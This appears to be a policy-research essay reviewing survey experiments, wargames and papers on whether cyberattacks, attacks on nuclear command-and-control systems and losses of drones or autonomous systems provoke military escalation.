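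Threatening to answer a cyberattack with a similar one is milder, but it has its own problems. A state may think it has a devastating cyber weapon, then find that its adversary's software makes the weapon nearly useless. In Good Authority's *Are cyber operations a U.S. retaliatory option*, Schneider adds that the best deterrent signals are costly, visible and credible, and that cyber operations often fail on all three counts. The target may not notice the attack or know who sent it. A government also cannot easily advertise the weapon beforehand, because the weapon may rely on a flaw that the target would quickly repair.

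Schneider argues that the United States needs two thresholds, a lower one to keep routine hacking by any state, including itself, from provoking violence, and a higher one to deter an attack that could cripple the country. To create them, she proposes that the United States aim its routine operations at adversaries' ability to hack and reserve punishment, including by non-cyber means, for attacks with violent effects on American citizens, infrastructure or nuclear capabilities. She also recommends a no-first-use policy, to answer the charge of hypocrisy, and systems that can recover quickly from attack.

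The two thresholds conflict because the more firmly people regard hacking as short of war, the harder it is to convince an adversary that some hacking is an exception. The higher threshold depends on an attack's effects, specifically violence against citizens and infrastructure, but the experiment suggests that many Americans would hesitate to enforce it in full even after thousands of deaths.

Kreps and Schneider therefore think cyberattacks are more useful for disabling an adversary's equipment than for frightening its leaders. In an example from Marks, an American operation knocked the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", offline on the day of the 2018 midterm elections, but there was no evidence that this had dissuaded Moscow from further cyberattacks.

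### Secrecy may matter more than the weapon

Besides using a different weapon, a cyberattack differs from an airstrike in that the victim may discover it late and may never be sure who did it. Survey respondents could therefore reasonably have assumed more doubt about who hacked a power plant than about who bombed one. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin tried to separate these features with a survey experiment that varied the means of attack, the damage, how certain the victim was of the attacker's identity, and how long it took to identify the attacker.

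Hedgecock and Sukin found that covertness had the largest effect on support for retaliation. Long delays and doubtful attribution lowered support after both physical attacks and cyberattacks. They found no evidence for the effects-based view, since support was high whatever the scale of the attack.

This only partly supports Kreps and Schneider. It is consistent with their view that damage alone does not determine the response, but it suggests that much of the apparent reaction to cyber means may be a reaction to secrecy. If the use of cyber means causes the restraint, a cyberattack stays below the firebreak even when everyone knows who did it. But if secrecy causes it, a cyberattack loses most of its protection from retaliation once the victim quickly traces it and names the culprit, and an unexplained pipeline explosion gains some protection.

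A larger experiment supports the claim about attribution. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) asked 2,025 Americans to choose among responses to cyberattacks and found that they were less willing to retaliate when the evidence about the attacker was less certain, though the effect depended on who the suspect was.

A state can deny an action even when there is little uncertainty about who was responsible. Russia could deny sending the unmarked soldiers who appeared in Ukraine in 2014, though few observers doubted where they had come from. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) studied this kind of denial by having cadets at the US Military Academy read about attacks that used cyber operations or proxy groups, two common ways for a state to distance itself from an attack. The cadets were more likely to choose an escalatory response to deniable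 attacks than to attacks a state could not deny, but the responses they chose were less intense.

One explanation starts with the victim's poor options. If a state attacks through a militia, ignoring the attack invites another, and hitting the militia does its sponsor little harm. To deter the sponsor, the victim has to do something that hurts it, which means escalating. The same could apply to hacking. But a denial of responsibility gives the victim political cover, which may lead it to choose a milder response.

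Other evidence suggests the opposite. In three survey experiments, Americans read that Iran or Qatar had attacked US commercial ships in the Persian Gulf, and all saw evidence that the country was guilty. Those told that the country denied the attack wanted a less escalatory response than those told that it had claimed responsibility. The cadets may differ from the public because officers learn to think about deterrence, or because using a proxy is a more elaborate way to hide responsibility than simply denying it. If the cadets' reaction is typical of officers, cyber operations would produce many small retaliations instead of a few large ones. That would be somewhat reassuring, but each exchange would be another chance for one side to misjudge the other.

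### Whether deaths close the gap

Kreps and Schneider's respondents read short scenarios. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues used television news reports, which are closer to the way people learn of a real attack. In October 2018 they showed people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel professionally made reports in the style of a trusted local channel. In the lethal version, terrorists derailed a train, killing seven passengers and injuring ten. In the non-lethal version, they attacked the railway's headquarters and stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. The attackers used either cyber or conventional means. A control group saw no report, and the full sample was 1,848 people.

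Participants then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes against military and civilian targets on a scale from 1 to 6. The table gives the average rating for each group that saw a report.

| Attack in the news report | All three countries | United States | United Kingdom | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, seven dead | 3.42 | 3.21 | 2.80 | 4.23 |
| Cyber, seven dead | 3.26 | 3.24 | 2.55 | 3.98 |
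| Conventional, money stolen | 3.23 | 3.07 | 2.53 | 4.07 |
| Cyber, money stolen | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.64 |

Shandler and colleagues conclude that there is a "lethality threshold", meaning that people respond less strongly to a cyberattack than to a conventional attack when nobody dies, but just as strongly when somebody does. If they are right, the firebreak would fail once an attack killed someone, which is when leaders would most need it.

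The numbers do not support this conclusion very well. Across the three countries, cyber means lowered support for retaliation by 0.16 points when people died and by 0.21 when they did not, which is nearly the same gap. After adjustment for politics, age and other characteristics, the gap for lethal attacks narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.079), but that is only weak evidence that the gap is zero. Overall, support was 0.19 points lower for cyberattacks than for conventional ones, and it differed by 0.21 between lethal and non-lethal attacks. The simplest reading is that means and effects matter by about the same amount, and that neither matters very much. Each step to the right on a seven-point political scale raised support by about a quarter of a point, more than either means or effects did.

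The American results are harder to reconcile with Kreps and Schneider. Americans who saw the lethal cyberattack supported retaliation as strongly as those who saw the lethal conventional one, and most of the overall pattern came from Britain and Israel. The different measures may explain some of this. Kreps and Schneider's figures are for airstrikes alone, whereas this scale combined cyber strikes with missile strikes, so a person who wanted to respond with a cyberattack could score as high as one who wanted to respond with missiles. The death tolls also differed greatly, with seven deaths in one study and thousands in the other.

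The study also found that anger explained a substantial part of the link between seeing an attack and supporting strikes, while anxiety and a sense of threat did not. Cyberattacks may therefore provoke less retaliation because they make people less angry. On a six-point scale, average anger was 2.21 after the lethal cyberattack and 2.38 after the lethal conventional one. The results for anxiety and threat cast some doubt on the suggestion that cyberattacks provoke less retaliation because they are less frightening.

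People in the control group, who saw no report of an attack, supported retaliation (3.33) about as much as those who saw a report of a deadly attack. A follow-up survey of 737 people suggested that the control group had imagined an attack with many casualties. The control group is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much an attack raises the demand for revenge, but comparisons between the attacks are unaffected.

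### Damage as a matter of degree

The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) cites another experiment, which found that support for harsher retaliation rises gradually as people judge an attack to be more severe, with "no bright line between a severe and a less-severe attack". The public preferred to answer a cyberattack in kind and supported escalation only under some conditions.

In Schelling's terms, hacking differs from bombing in kind, while cyberattacks differ from one another only in degree. There seems to be no level of damage from hacking at which public opinion suddenly changes, so a government trying to stay just below the point of provoking a military response would have to guess where that point was. Shandler and colleagues' lethality threshold would help locate it if the evidence for such a threshold were stronger.

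The curve conflicts with Hedgecock and Sukin's finding that the scale of an attack made no difference, perhaps partly because of how researchers ask the question. People may want some retaliation after almost any attack but reserve the harshest kinds for the worst ones. Researchers would see that difference if they asked how severely to retaliate, but not if they asked only whether to retaliate.

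Deaths in an allied country raise Americans' support for retaliation less than deaths at home do. In December 2022, researchers gave 1,424 Americans a scenario in which Russia launched a cyberattack on the United Kingdom or China launched one on Japan. Half the participants read that more than a hundred people in the allied country had died, and this had no detectable effect on their support for retaliation. A reminder of the alliance's mutual defence commitment raised support for a cyber response but not for a conventional one. Support for a cyber response was also higher in the Russian scenario than in the Chinese one, but support for a conventional response was not.

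The researchers also warned participants that the enemy might strike back in the same way, which most such surveys do not do. Average support was 3.37 on a six-point scale for cyber retaliation and 3.26 for conventional retaliation, a small preference for staying in the same domain. No participant read about a physical attack on an ally, so the experiment cannot show whether a bombing would have produced more support for retaliation.

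### From survey answers to government decisions

A survey of the public doesn't measure what leaders would do, though leaders may care about the results. Shandler and colleagues note that scholars have gradually come to agree that public opinion has a measurable effect on decisions about sustained military operations. An elected president considering airstrikes would rather have 55% support than 42%, but could still order them with 42%. That support might also grow quickly, since it exists before the president has made any case for bombing another country.

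Leaders can also influence public opinion. Kreps and Das found that support for retaliation was higher when both American political parties agreed on who had carried out a cyberattack. A government that wanted to strike back could publish its evidence to persuade the opposition. If it wanted to avoid a strike, it could emphasise its doubts or keep the attack secret, so that the public had little to react to.

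Governments' responses to past cyberattacks are at least consistent with restraint. In 2020 Israel said it had stopped a cyberattack, reportedly by hackers linked to Iran, that aimed to add chlorine to its water supply. A few years earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security reported that Russian operatives had got into the control rooms of American power plants. Shandler and colleagues point out that the public military response was muted in both cases and would surely have been stronger if the intruders had entered in person. Kaminska (2021), in *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*, links the American habit of tolerating cyberattacks to uncertainty about them. This is closer to Hedgecock and Sukin's explanation than to one based on a reaction against a kind of weapon.

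Statistical studies of international cyber incidents have mostly found little escalation either. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen wrote in a 2019 Cato Institute study, which Marks describes, that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them." But nobody died in the Israeli and American cases, so a government that judged attacks only by their effects would also have held back. No state has yet had to decide how to respond to a cyberattack that killed thousands of its citizens.

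Officials may also reason differently from the public. The Atlantic Council contributor says the military usually analyzes and responds to attacks according to their effects, so officers may be more willing than voters to treat a destructive cyberattack as equivalent to a bombing. But Schneider, relying largely on wargames, thinks American decision-makers share the public's restraint.

A larger gap in the evidence is that nearly all of these participants were American, and the rest were British or Israeli. A firebreak has to work on both sides, and none of the experiments tested how Russians, Chinese or Iranians would respond to a cyberattack that killed their compatriots. American leaders who assumed that other publics would be as restrained as their own might approve a damaging operation, believing it was safely below the threshold for war. If the other side judged the operation by the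 damage it did rather than the means used, the result would be inadvertent escalation.

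## How cyber operations could lead to nuclear use

Survey respondents and governments have mostly shown restraint after cyberattacks on power plants, banks and water systems. An operation against nuclear forces could provoke a much stronger reaction, even if it killed nobody, because the victim would have to consider whether it could still retaliate if a nuclear attack followed. Nuclear forces depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn them, carry orders to them and restrain them. A state whose NC3 fails may be unable to launch any of its missiles, even if all of them are intact.

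An attacker may accidentally disrupt nuclear command, control and communications because of entanglement, the sharing of sensors, networks, bases or weapons between conventional and nuclear forces. For example, an air force that hacks a communications network to slow an enemy's tanks might also cut off some of the enemy's nuclear commanders. Entanglement can also make an attack on one kind of force look like an attack on the other. Some American communications and early-warning systems serve both, and every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has aircraft or missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons.

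### How an intrusion could be misread

James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) describes several ways cyber operations could lead to a nuclear crisis that neither side wanted. The oldest is that a government afraid of being disarmed could use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. Acton thinks such a government would be more likely to use a few weapons, to terrify its rival into backing down, than to launch an all-out strike. It might also threaten nuclear use or move its mobile missiles out of their bases, either of which could make nuclear use more likely later.

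Cyber operations could add to a state's fear of losing the ability to use its nuclear weapons. Spying inside a command network might reveal where mobile launchers are, and a cyberattack might block launch orders. Acton doubts that anyone could build a permanent "kill switch", since a state with enough time could find other ways to pass on its orders. The best realistic weapon would be a "pause button" that gains time for missiles and bombs to destroy the state's nuclear forces. But the danger depends on what the target believes. Chinese analysts worry about infiltration of their country's nuclear command, control and communications systems. Russian experts have disagreed in public. Some say the command systems of strategic forces are too isolated to hack, while another says cyber weapons are probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats.

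Cyberattacks are also hard to rule out. A false warning of a missile attack ends when no missiles arrive, but a cyberattack on NC3 might leave no sign until a launch order fails. A government that thinks its rival has excellent hackers could therefore conclude, without any evidence, that it is under attack. If an old component breaks down in a crisis, the operators might blame hackers, especially if they would otherwise be blamed themselves.

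Espionage could be mistaken for an attack. Nuclear rivals have good reason to watch each other's forces, if only to see whether an attack is coming. If one plants spying software in the other's NC3 and the other finds it during a crisis, leaders may have to decide how to respond before analysts can work out what the software does. Even if the analysts establish that it only copies data, the intruder could use the same weakness to insert destructive software, or use the stolen data to help aim a disarming strike. The discovery also proves that some of the victim's defences have failed, whereas a state rarely learns whether a satellite has seen through its camouflage.

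A state could infect its rival's nuclear networks without meaning to. Attackers usually cannot test malware on the real target without revealing it, so they rely on intelligence about how the target connects to other networks. If that intelligence is wrong, malware meant for an air-defence system may spread into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Physically separating a network from others reduces this risk but does not remove it.

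A state may also misidentify the intruder. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that hackers had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed that Baghdad was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Several countries have reason to spy on American nuclear forces, so in a crisis with one of them, Washington could easily blame it for another's intrusion.

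These misreadings can be dangerous even for a state that does not expect to be disarmed. During a war with Russia, American officials who believed that hackers were attacking their early-warning system might infer that Moscow was trying to blind American missile defences before a nuclear attack. When Acton wrote, American policy explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on NC3.

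Fear of hacking can also raise the risk of nuclear use in peacetime. A state might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its weapons because it worries that hackers could use them to disable the weapons. Or it might delegate launch authority to lower-ranking officers, one of whom could mistake a communications failure for an attack.

Acton's case rests mainly on reasoning about what leaders might do. The 1998 hack shows that officials can blame the wrong country under pressure, but it did not involve nuclear forces or start a war.

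### A wargame with 580 players

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to test how people respond to such threats. Teams of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which faces an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, the neighbour incites an uprising in a border region and declares that it now rules the region. In the second, it invades and mobilises its nuclear forces, and players learn that it is considering using them first. Each team wrote a response plan for each scenario, and the players then answered a survey. The game had 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the Naval War College, Harvard, Norway and Argentina. About 71% of players were American, and 16% described themselves as nuclear experts.

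The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups and varied two handouts. One stated whether the team had a cyber exploit, here a way to attack Other State's NC3. The other stated whether the team had a vulnerability, meaning that Other State had a way to attack theirs. The wording was nearly identical. In each case the attack would probably succeed and would cut off the victim's ability to launch nuclear weapons, but nobody knew for how long. The game tested three hypotheses:

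- Uncertainty leads to pre-emption. Teams with a vulnerability fear losing their weapons, so they use them early, put them on alert or delegate authority to launch them.
- Uncertainty leads to restraint. Teams that doubt their own systems avoid nuclear use and risky attacks.
- Misplaced certainty leads to aggression. Teams with an exploit trust it too much and launch counterforce attacks, which are attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

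No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. All of those had an exploit.

| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | Used the cyber exploit, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | Not given one |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | Not given one |

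In the second scenario, 81% of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert. The share was almost 90% among teams with an exploit and lowest among those with only a vulnerability.

The numbers of teams are small. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly six teams with only an exploit used nuclear weapons, and three with both an exploit and a vulnerability. The probability that all nine would have had an exploit by chance is well under 1%, so the link between exploits and nuclear use is fairly convincing. The difference between six teams and three could easily be due to chance, as could the gap in nuclear alerts in the first scenario.

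The fear of losing weapons did not have the effect the first hypothesis predicts. No team's plan gave a cyber vulnerability as its reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players with only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, often because they doubted the weapons would work. Most teams were also reluctant for other reasons, and one player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use the nuclear arsenal.

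Exploits encouraged other kinds of attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about counterforce in their plans. Twenty of them relied on the cyber exploit, and another 19 combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes on nuclear sites. Only four planned such attacks without it. Just over 30% of teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players called the exploit less escalatory because it was covert.

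Some teams responded to a vulnerability by delegating authority to launch nuclear weapons. One told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked its NC3, even without a nuclear attack. Another proposed announcing that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Schneider and colleagues illustrate this behaviour with examples from the plans, so its frequency is less clear than how often teams chose nuclear alert or use.

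They conclude that confidence in an exploit is more dangerous than uncertainty about a vulnerability. In their view, vulnerabilities are dangerous mainly because the remedies for them, such as delegation and automation, make accidental nuclear use more likely.

### What the game can and cannot show

Schneider and colleagues call their game quasi-experimental. They assigned the handouts at random, so they can attribute differences between the groups to the handouts with more confidence than a historian comparing real crises could. The format also held people's attention. In an online version, 97.5% of players correctly answered questions about the scenario, compared with 73% of people who received the same material as a survey.

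The percentages are not estimates of what real governments would do. Few of the players had held high office, and none faced real consequences. The researchers also made the exploit unrealistically powerful, reasoning that if it had no effect, weaker ones wouldn't either. It did have an effect, so the game doesn't show whether a more realistic exploit would have one.

Some of the players' confidence was also arguably justified, because according to their handout the exploit would probably work. Better evidence of overconfidence comes from the teams that invented an exploit, and from those that planned to repair their vulnerability although they had been told it was unclear how.

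The biggest limitation is that nobody played Other State. Teams made one move in each scenario and never learned how their neighbour responded. Acton's mechanisms mostly concern that response, such as what a government does when it finds strange software in its NC3 and has an hour to decide what it means, and the game did not put anyone in that position. The game was also a fairly weak test of the pressure to use weapons before losing them, because a government feels that pressure only if it believes its weapons still work, and some players thought the enemy's exploit would already stop them from launching.

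The game does show how an attacker might underestimate the danger of hacking NC3. Players chose to attack it partly because hacking seemed mild, but Acton gives good reasons to think the target would see it as preparation for a nuclear strike.

### Calm periods and acute crises

The game is also relevant to a theory about when cyber operations are dangerous. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Jason Healey and Robert Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations reduce tension between rivals in ordinary times but increase it in acute crises. They call the calming effect "pressure release", because hacking gives leaders a way to respond without killing anyone. For example, after Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people. He still allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer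 systems, and Iran did not respond violently.

Healey and Jervis describe three ways this could change. Hacking could become so aggressive that it sparks a crisis itself. A crisis that started over something else could lead states to use cyber weapons they had been holding back. And once war seems likely, states may gain an advantage by using cyber weapons first, because the flaws these weapons rely on may not last. Healey and Jervis call this third change the "escalation inversion", since the features that made hacking a safe option in calm times now encourage an early attack. They compare the pressure to strike early to the mobilisation timetables of 1914.

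Healey and Jervis see a danger in the restraint that Kreps and Schneider found among the American public. That restraint would make an immediate military response to a cyberattack less likely, but it could also make a surprise attack more likely, because an enemy that expects a mild response even to a destructive cyberattack has more reason to try one.

Healey and Jervis also point out that nearly all the evidence of restraint in cyberspace comes from after 1991, when the major powers had little wish to fight each other, so the restraint may have been a result of that peace. As evidence that cyber conflict is intensifying, they cite increasingly serious attacks and the growth of the main US cyber force from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018. These trends show that states are investing more and taking more risks, but they are weaker evidence that hacking will start a war, since none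 of those attacks did.

The wargame fits the theory in one respect. In the first scenario, 45% of teams with only an exploit used it. Teams that also had a vulnerability used theirs about half as often, so fear of a response in kind seems to have held some of them back. That difference disappeared in the second scenario, which was more intense. But the scenarios were always played in that order, and many teams said they had been saving the exploit for later, so the increase in use may reflect the order of play as well as the severity of the crisis.

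### How the shape of a network changes the risk

Acton treats entanglement as a danger in itself. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that its effect also depends on how a network is built. If a few large hubs handle most of the information, the network is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can disable much of it. A network of many small nodes with several routes between them can keep working after losing some nodes. Classifying networks by both structure and entanglement gives four cases.

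| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems shared | Highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest risk of accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear and conventional systems separate | Highest risk of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, least efficient and most expensive |

Schneider hypothesizes from network theory that deliberate nuclear use is most likely where an attacker can be sure of the result. If a separate nuclear network depends on a few hubs, an attacker who can disable them knows exactly what will be lost and may risk a first strike. If conventional forces share those hubs, they become attractive targets in a conventional war, and the victim may misread the attack. A dense shared network is harder to disable, but its complexity makes accidents more likely. Schneider has not tested these hypotheses against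 actual crises.

Real nuclear systems combine several of these types. The American warning system once depended on a few satellites that had little other use. It now draws on many sensors, most of which an enemy could disable without doing much harm. But their data flow into a small number of processing centres, where machine-learning software combines them. Schneider thinks the most dangerous of the likely attacks is one that corrupts data. Even a brief deception could be enough, because operators who find that some of the data are false may distrust the rest. Forces on high alert would then have to decide what to do without reliable information.

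An attacker could also undermine trust without entering the network. In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, Hersman (2020) calls this a "front-door" attack, in which the attacker uses false stories and forged videos to turn the public against the leaders who control nuclear weapons. Secrecy protects NC3 from spies but may make this problem worse, because it leaves the public with few reliable facts for judging a rumour.

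### Recent cases in Ukraine and South Asia

Wilfred Wan's 2026 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, describes recent conflicts in which conventional, cyber and nuclear forces overlapped. The clearest example is Operation Spider Web. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields across Russia with 117 drones that it had trained with AI. The drones reportedly cost at most a few thousand dollars each. Ukraine was apparently targeting the long-range aircraft that had been firing cruise missiles at it, but an estimated 10 to 13 of the bombers it disabled could also carry nuclear weapons.

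Russia therefore had to judge whether Ukraine had meant to weaken its nuclear forces, and whether Western governments had helped. Ukraine reportedly had not told the United States in advance. Seven months earlier, Russia had changed its nuclear doctrine to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear-armed one. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but Wan notes that there was no such clamour from officials.

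The attack shows that a state can lose some of its nuclear bombers to conventional weapons without using nuclear weapons in response. But it is a poor test of Acton's mechanisms, because Russia could see the damage, knew who had caused it, and still had nuclear missiles on land and at sea. It therefore had little reason to fear that it was about to lose the ability to retaliate. A hidden fault in the network that controls all of Russia's nuclear forces would be much harder to assess.

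In the first hours of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack hit the Viasat satellite network, probably to disrupt Ukrainian military communications. This fits Healey and Jervis's prediction that states will use cyber weapons at the start of a war, but Russia had already decided to invade. Wan also reports incidents in which hackers interfered with satellite infrastructure and triggered false missile alarms, none of which led to nuclear escalation. Similar incidents between two nuclear-armed states would be more dangerous, since both rely on satellites for warning.

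During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, mainstream broadcasters in both countries carried AI-generated reports of captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets. The fighting ended without nuclear use, but the case shows how quickly false information of the kind Hersman describes can spread between nuclear powers.

### When the cyber firebreak holds

A firebreak between hacking and war is most likely to hold when the target is sure it could still retaliate after the worst possible cyberattack. The target also needs time to find out who broke in and why, and its leaders have more time when they do not expect a war. The firebreak is weakest when an intrusion reaches nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems during a crisis and the government fears that a disarming strike will follow. The government may then give little weight to the fact that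 the attacker used software and killed nobody.

States can strengthen the firebreak by making their own forces harder to disable. Only the crew of an American missile submarine on patrol knows where it is, so a spy in the command network cannot find out. Acton suggests other states consider whether they need to track their mobile missiles once the missiles leave their bases. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with more connections and fewer central hubs, partly because an attacker who doubts an exploit will work has less reason to build a war plan around it.

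Restraint by attackers would also help, but it is difficult to arrange. Acton proposes that only a head of state or government be able to approve an operation against another state's NC3, and that advisers always offer an alternative that leaves NC3 alone. States could also agree not to hack each other's NC3. The United States and Russia held initial discussions about this in 2021. Nobody could verify such an agreement in the usual way, and entanglement would make it hard to agree on which networks it covered. Acton thinks fear of a response in kind might still enforce it, and points out that Chinese hacking to steal commercial secrets fell after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to stop it.

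The wargame gives some reason to doubt this. In the second scenario, 92% of the teams that had both an exploit and a vulnerability attacked Other State's NC3, although they knew Other State could do the same to theirs. Those players had not promised to refrain, and a formal agreement might have stopped some of them. But a government that believes a nuclear attack is coming may decide that breaking the agreement is safer.

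## Whether attacks by and on machines are treated as less serious

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had crossed into its airspace, and Moscow did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew aboard, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Governments may treat attacks on machines as less serious than attacks on people, much as they seem to treat hacking as less serious than bombing. If so, AI could make some crises easier to contain, because it lets machines replace crews in more jobs.

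A government that responds mildly to the loss of a drone may react very differently when a drone kills its citizens. Cyberattacks by AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, are a separate problem. Governments' restraint over hacking developed when people directed most operations and prepared them slowly.

### The loss of a drone

In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues that a state is likely to retaliate less for a downed drone than for a downed crewed aircraft, because it has less practical need to weaken the rival's forces and its officials are less angry. To test this, he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played an American military planning cell during a territorial dispute between two fictional countries, Katunia and the US ally Dakastan. In the scenario, a Katunian missile shot down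 an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

| Recommendation | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crewed aircraft (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
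| Recovery mission into Katunia | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Diplomacy, threats or a show of force, without strikes | 4 | 0 |

Seven teams is a very small sample, but all three teams that lost a crew chose strikes, and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were the three that had lost a crew. The discussions also differed in tone. An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said "The gloves are off," while a player who had lost a drone suggested sending Katunia a bill for it.

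The teams that lost drones still wanted to respond, because they worried that ignoring the attack would invite another. One threatened to retaliate militarily for future attacks and planned to escort its drones with fighter jets. The escorts would have put pilots back within reach of the missiles, so the next incident could have been much more serious.

In the crewed version of the scenario, people were aboard the aircraft and died. Lin-Greenberg separated the effect of their presence from the effect of their deaths in a survey of 158 US military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. Some read that the pilot had died, and others that the pilot had been captured or rescued. Even when the pilot survived, the officers wanted stronger retaliation than they did for a drone, so the presence of a crew seems to matter in itself.

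All the players were on the American side, and nobody played Katunia. The aircraft was also a remotely piloted drone that cost about $4 million, and no AI made its decisions. The price may matter less than it seems. After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that "We had nobody in the drone." CIMSEC's *U.S.-China Tensions and How Unmanned Military Craft Raise the Risk of War* repeats a quip among space experts that "Satellites have no mothers", but destroying a satellite that warns of nuclear attack could frighten its owner far more than the loss of a reconnaissance plane and its crew.

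### Cheaper losses can mean more incidents

When states respond with restraint to the loss of a drone, shooting at drones becomes safer. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame showing that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. Governments may also send drones where they would not send pilots. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they do not bear the full consequences.

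An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that moral hazard makes uncrewed systems escalatory. Its best example is from 10 February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia intervened to calm the situation.

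The article's inference that Iran would not have risked a crewed aircraft on such a flight is plausible, but it is a guess about Iranian reasoning. The episode partly supports Lin-Greenberg, since Israel widened its strikes after losing a crewed jet. It also exposes a gap in the wargames, which tested how a drone's owner would respond to losing it, whereas in 2018 the country the drone had entered escalated.

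According to an article on the website of CIMSEC, a maritime security forum, a navy that considers uncrewed ships less escalatory may send them closer to a rival's coast or defences. The rival might then conclude that an attack is imminent.

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, accepts that drones make conflict more frequent, but argues that each clash is less likely to escalate. The total danger depends on both the number of clashes and the chance that each one escalates. As a hypothetical example, suppose 6% of incidents involving crewed aircraft lead to serious fighting, compared with 2% of those involving drones. Drones would then reduce the danger only if they caused fewer than three times as many incidents as crewed aircraft would have. If 50 drone incidents replaced 10 crewed ones, the expected number of serious clashes would rise from 0.6 to 1.

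Reliable figures for real incidents would be hard to produce. *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, a 2018 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that analysts did not have a good or consistent understanding of how drones affect escalation.

Machines may also reassure an ally less than soldiers do. Schelling observed that a small American force on allied soil cannot stop an invasion, but that its deaths would make it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines robots replacing American soldiers on the Korean border, and suggests that South Korea might then doubt the American commitment and build up its own forces, possibly with nuclear weapons. A RAND wargame summarised by DefenceTalk suggested, however, that allies may not see a switch to uncrewed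 systems as a weaker commitment. The speed of autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation in that game.

### A killing that nobody may have ordered

The restraint that states show after losing a drone is a poor guide to how they would respond if an autonomous patrol vessel killed two members of a coastguard crew. Nobody may have decided to kill them. The victims' government could treat that doubt as a reason to hold back, or it could suspect that the other side was using it to hide a deliberate attack.

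Leys illustrates the hopeful version with a hypothetical Russian air-defence battery in Syria that shoots down a Turkish military jet in Turkish airspace, with several prominent politicians aboard. Russia says that its targeting software may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty. The United States does not want to fight Russia, so it treats the shooting as a possible accident and calls for inspections or the withdrawal of the battery. Leys writes, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." The explanation can work even if it is false, as long as the governments involved prefer it to war.

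A government that did order the attack could also blame a malfunction, so the victim learns very little from the claim alone. An innocent government could make the claim more credible by doing something a guilty one would be reluctant to do, such as withdrawing every vessel of that type from service or letting foreign engineers examine the software. Few navies would want to do either during a crisis. Even an unconvincing denial may soften the victim's response, though the survey experiments on deniable attacks gave mixed results.

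In another of Leys's scenarios, an American combat drone in the South China Sea classifies a Chinese air-defence system's radar as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines, along with the logs that might have explained their behaviour. Each government accuses the other of provoking the conflict, and fighting follows. The leaders know about as little as those in the Turkish case, but the United States and China already expect the worst of each other, whereas in the Turkish case Washington has a strong reason to accept Moscow's account. Both scenarios are thought experiments, so they cannot show which outcome is more common.

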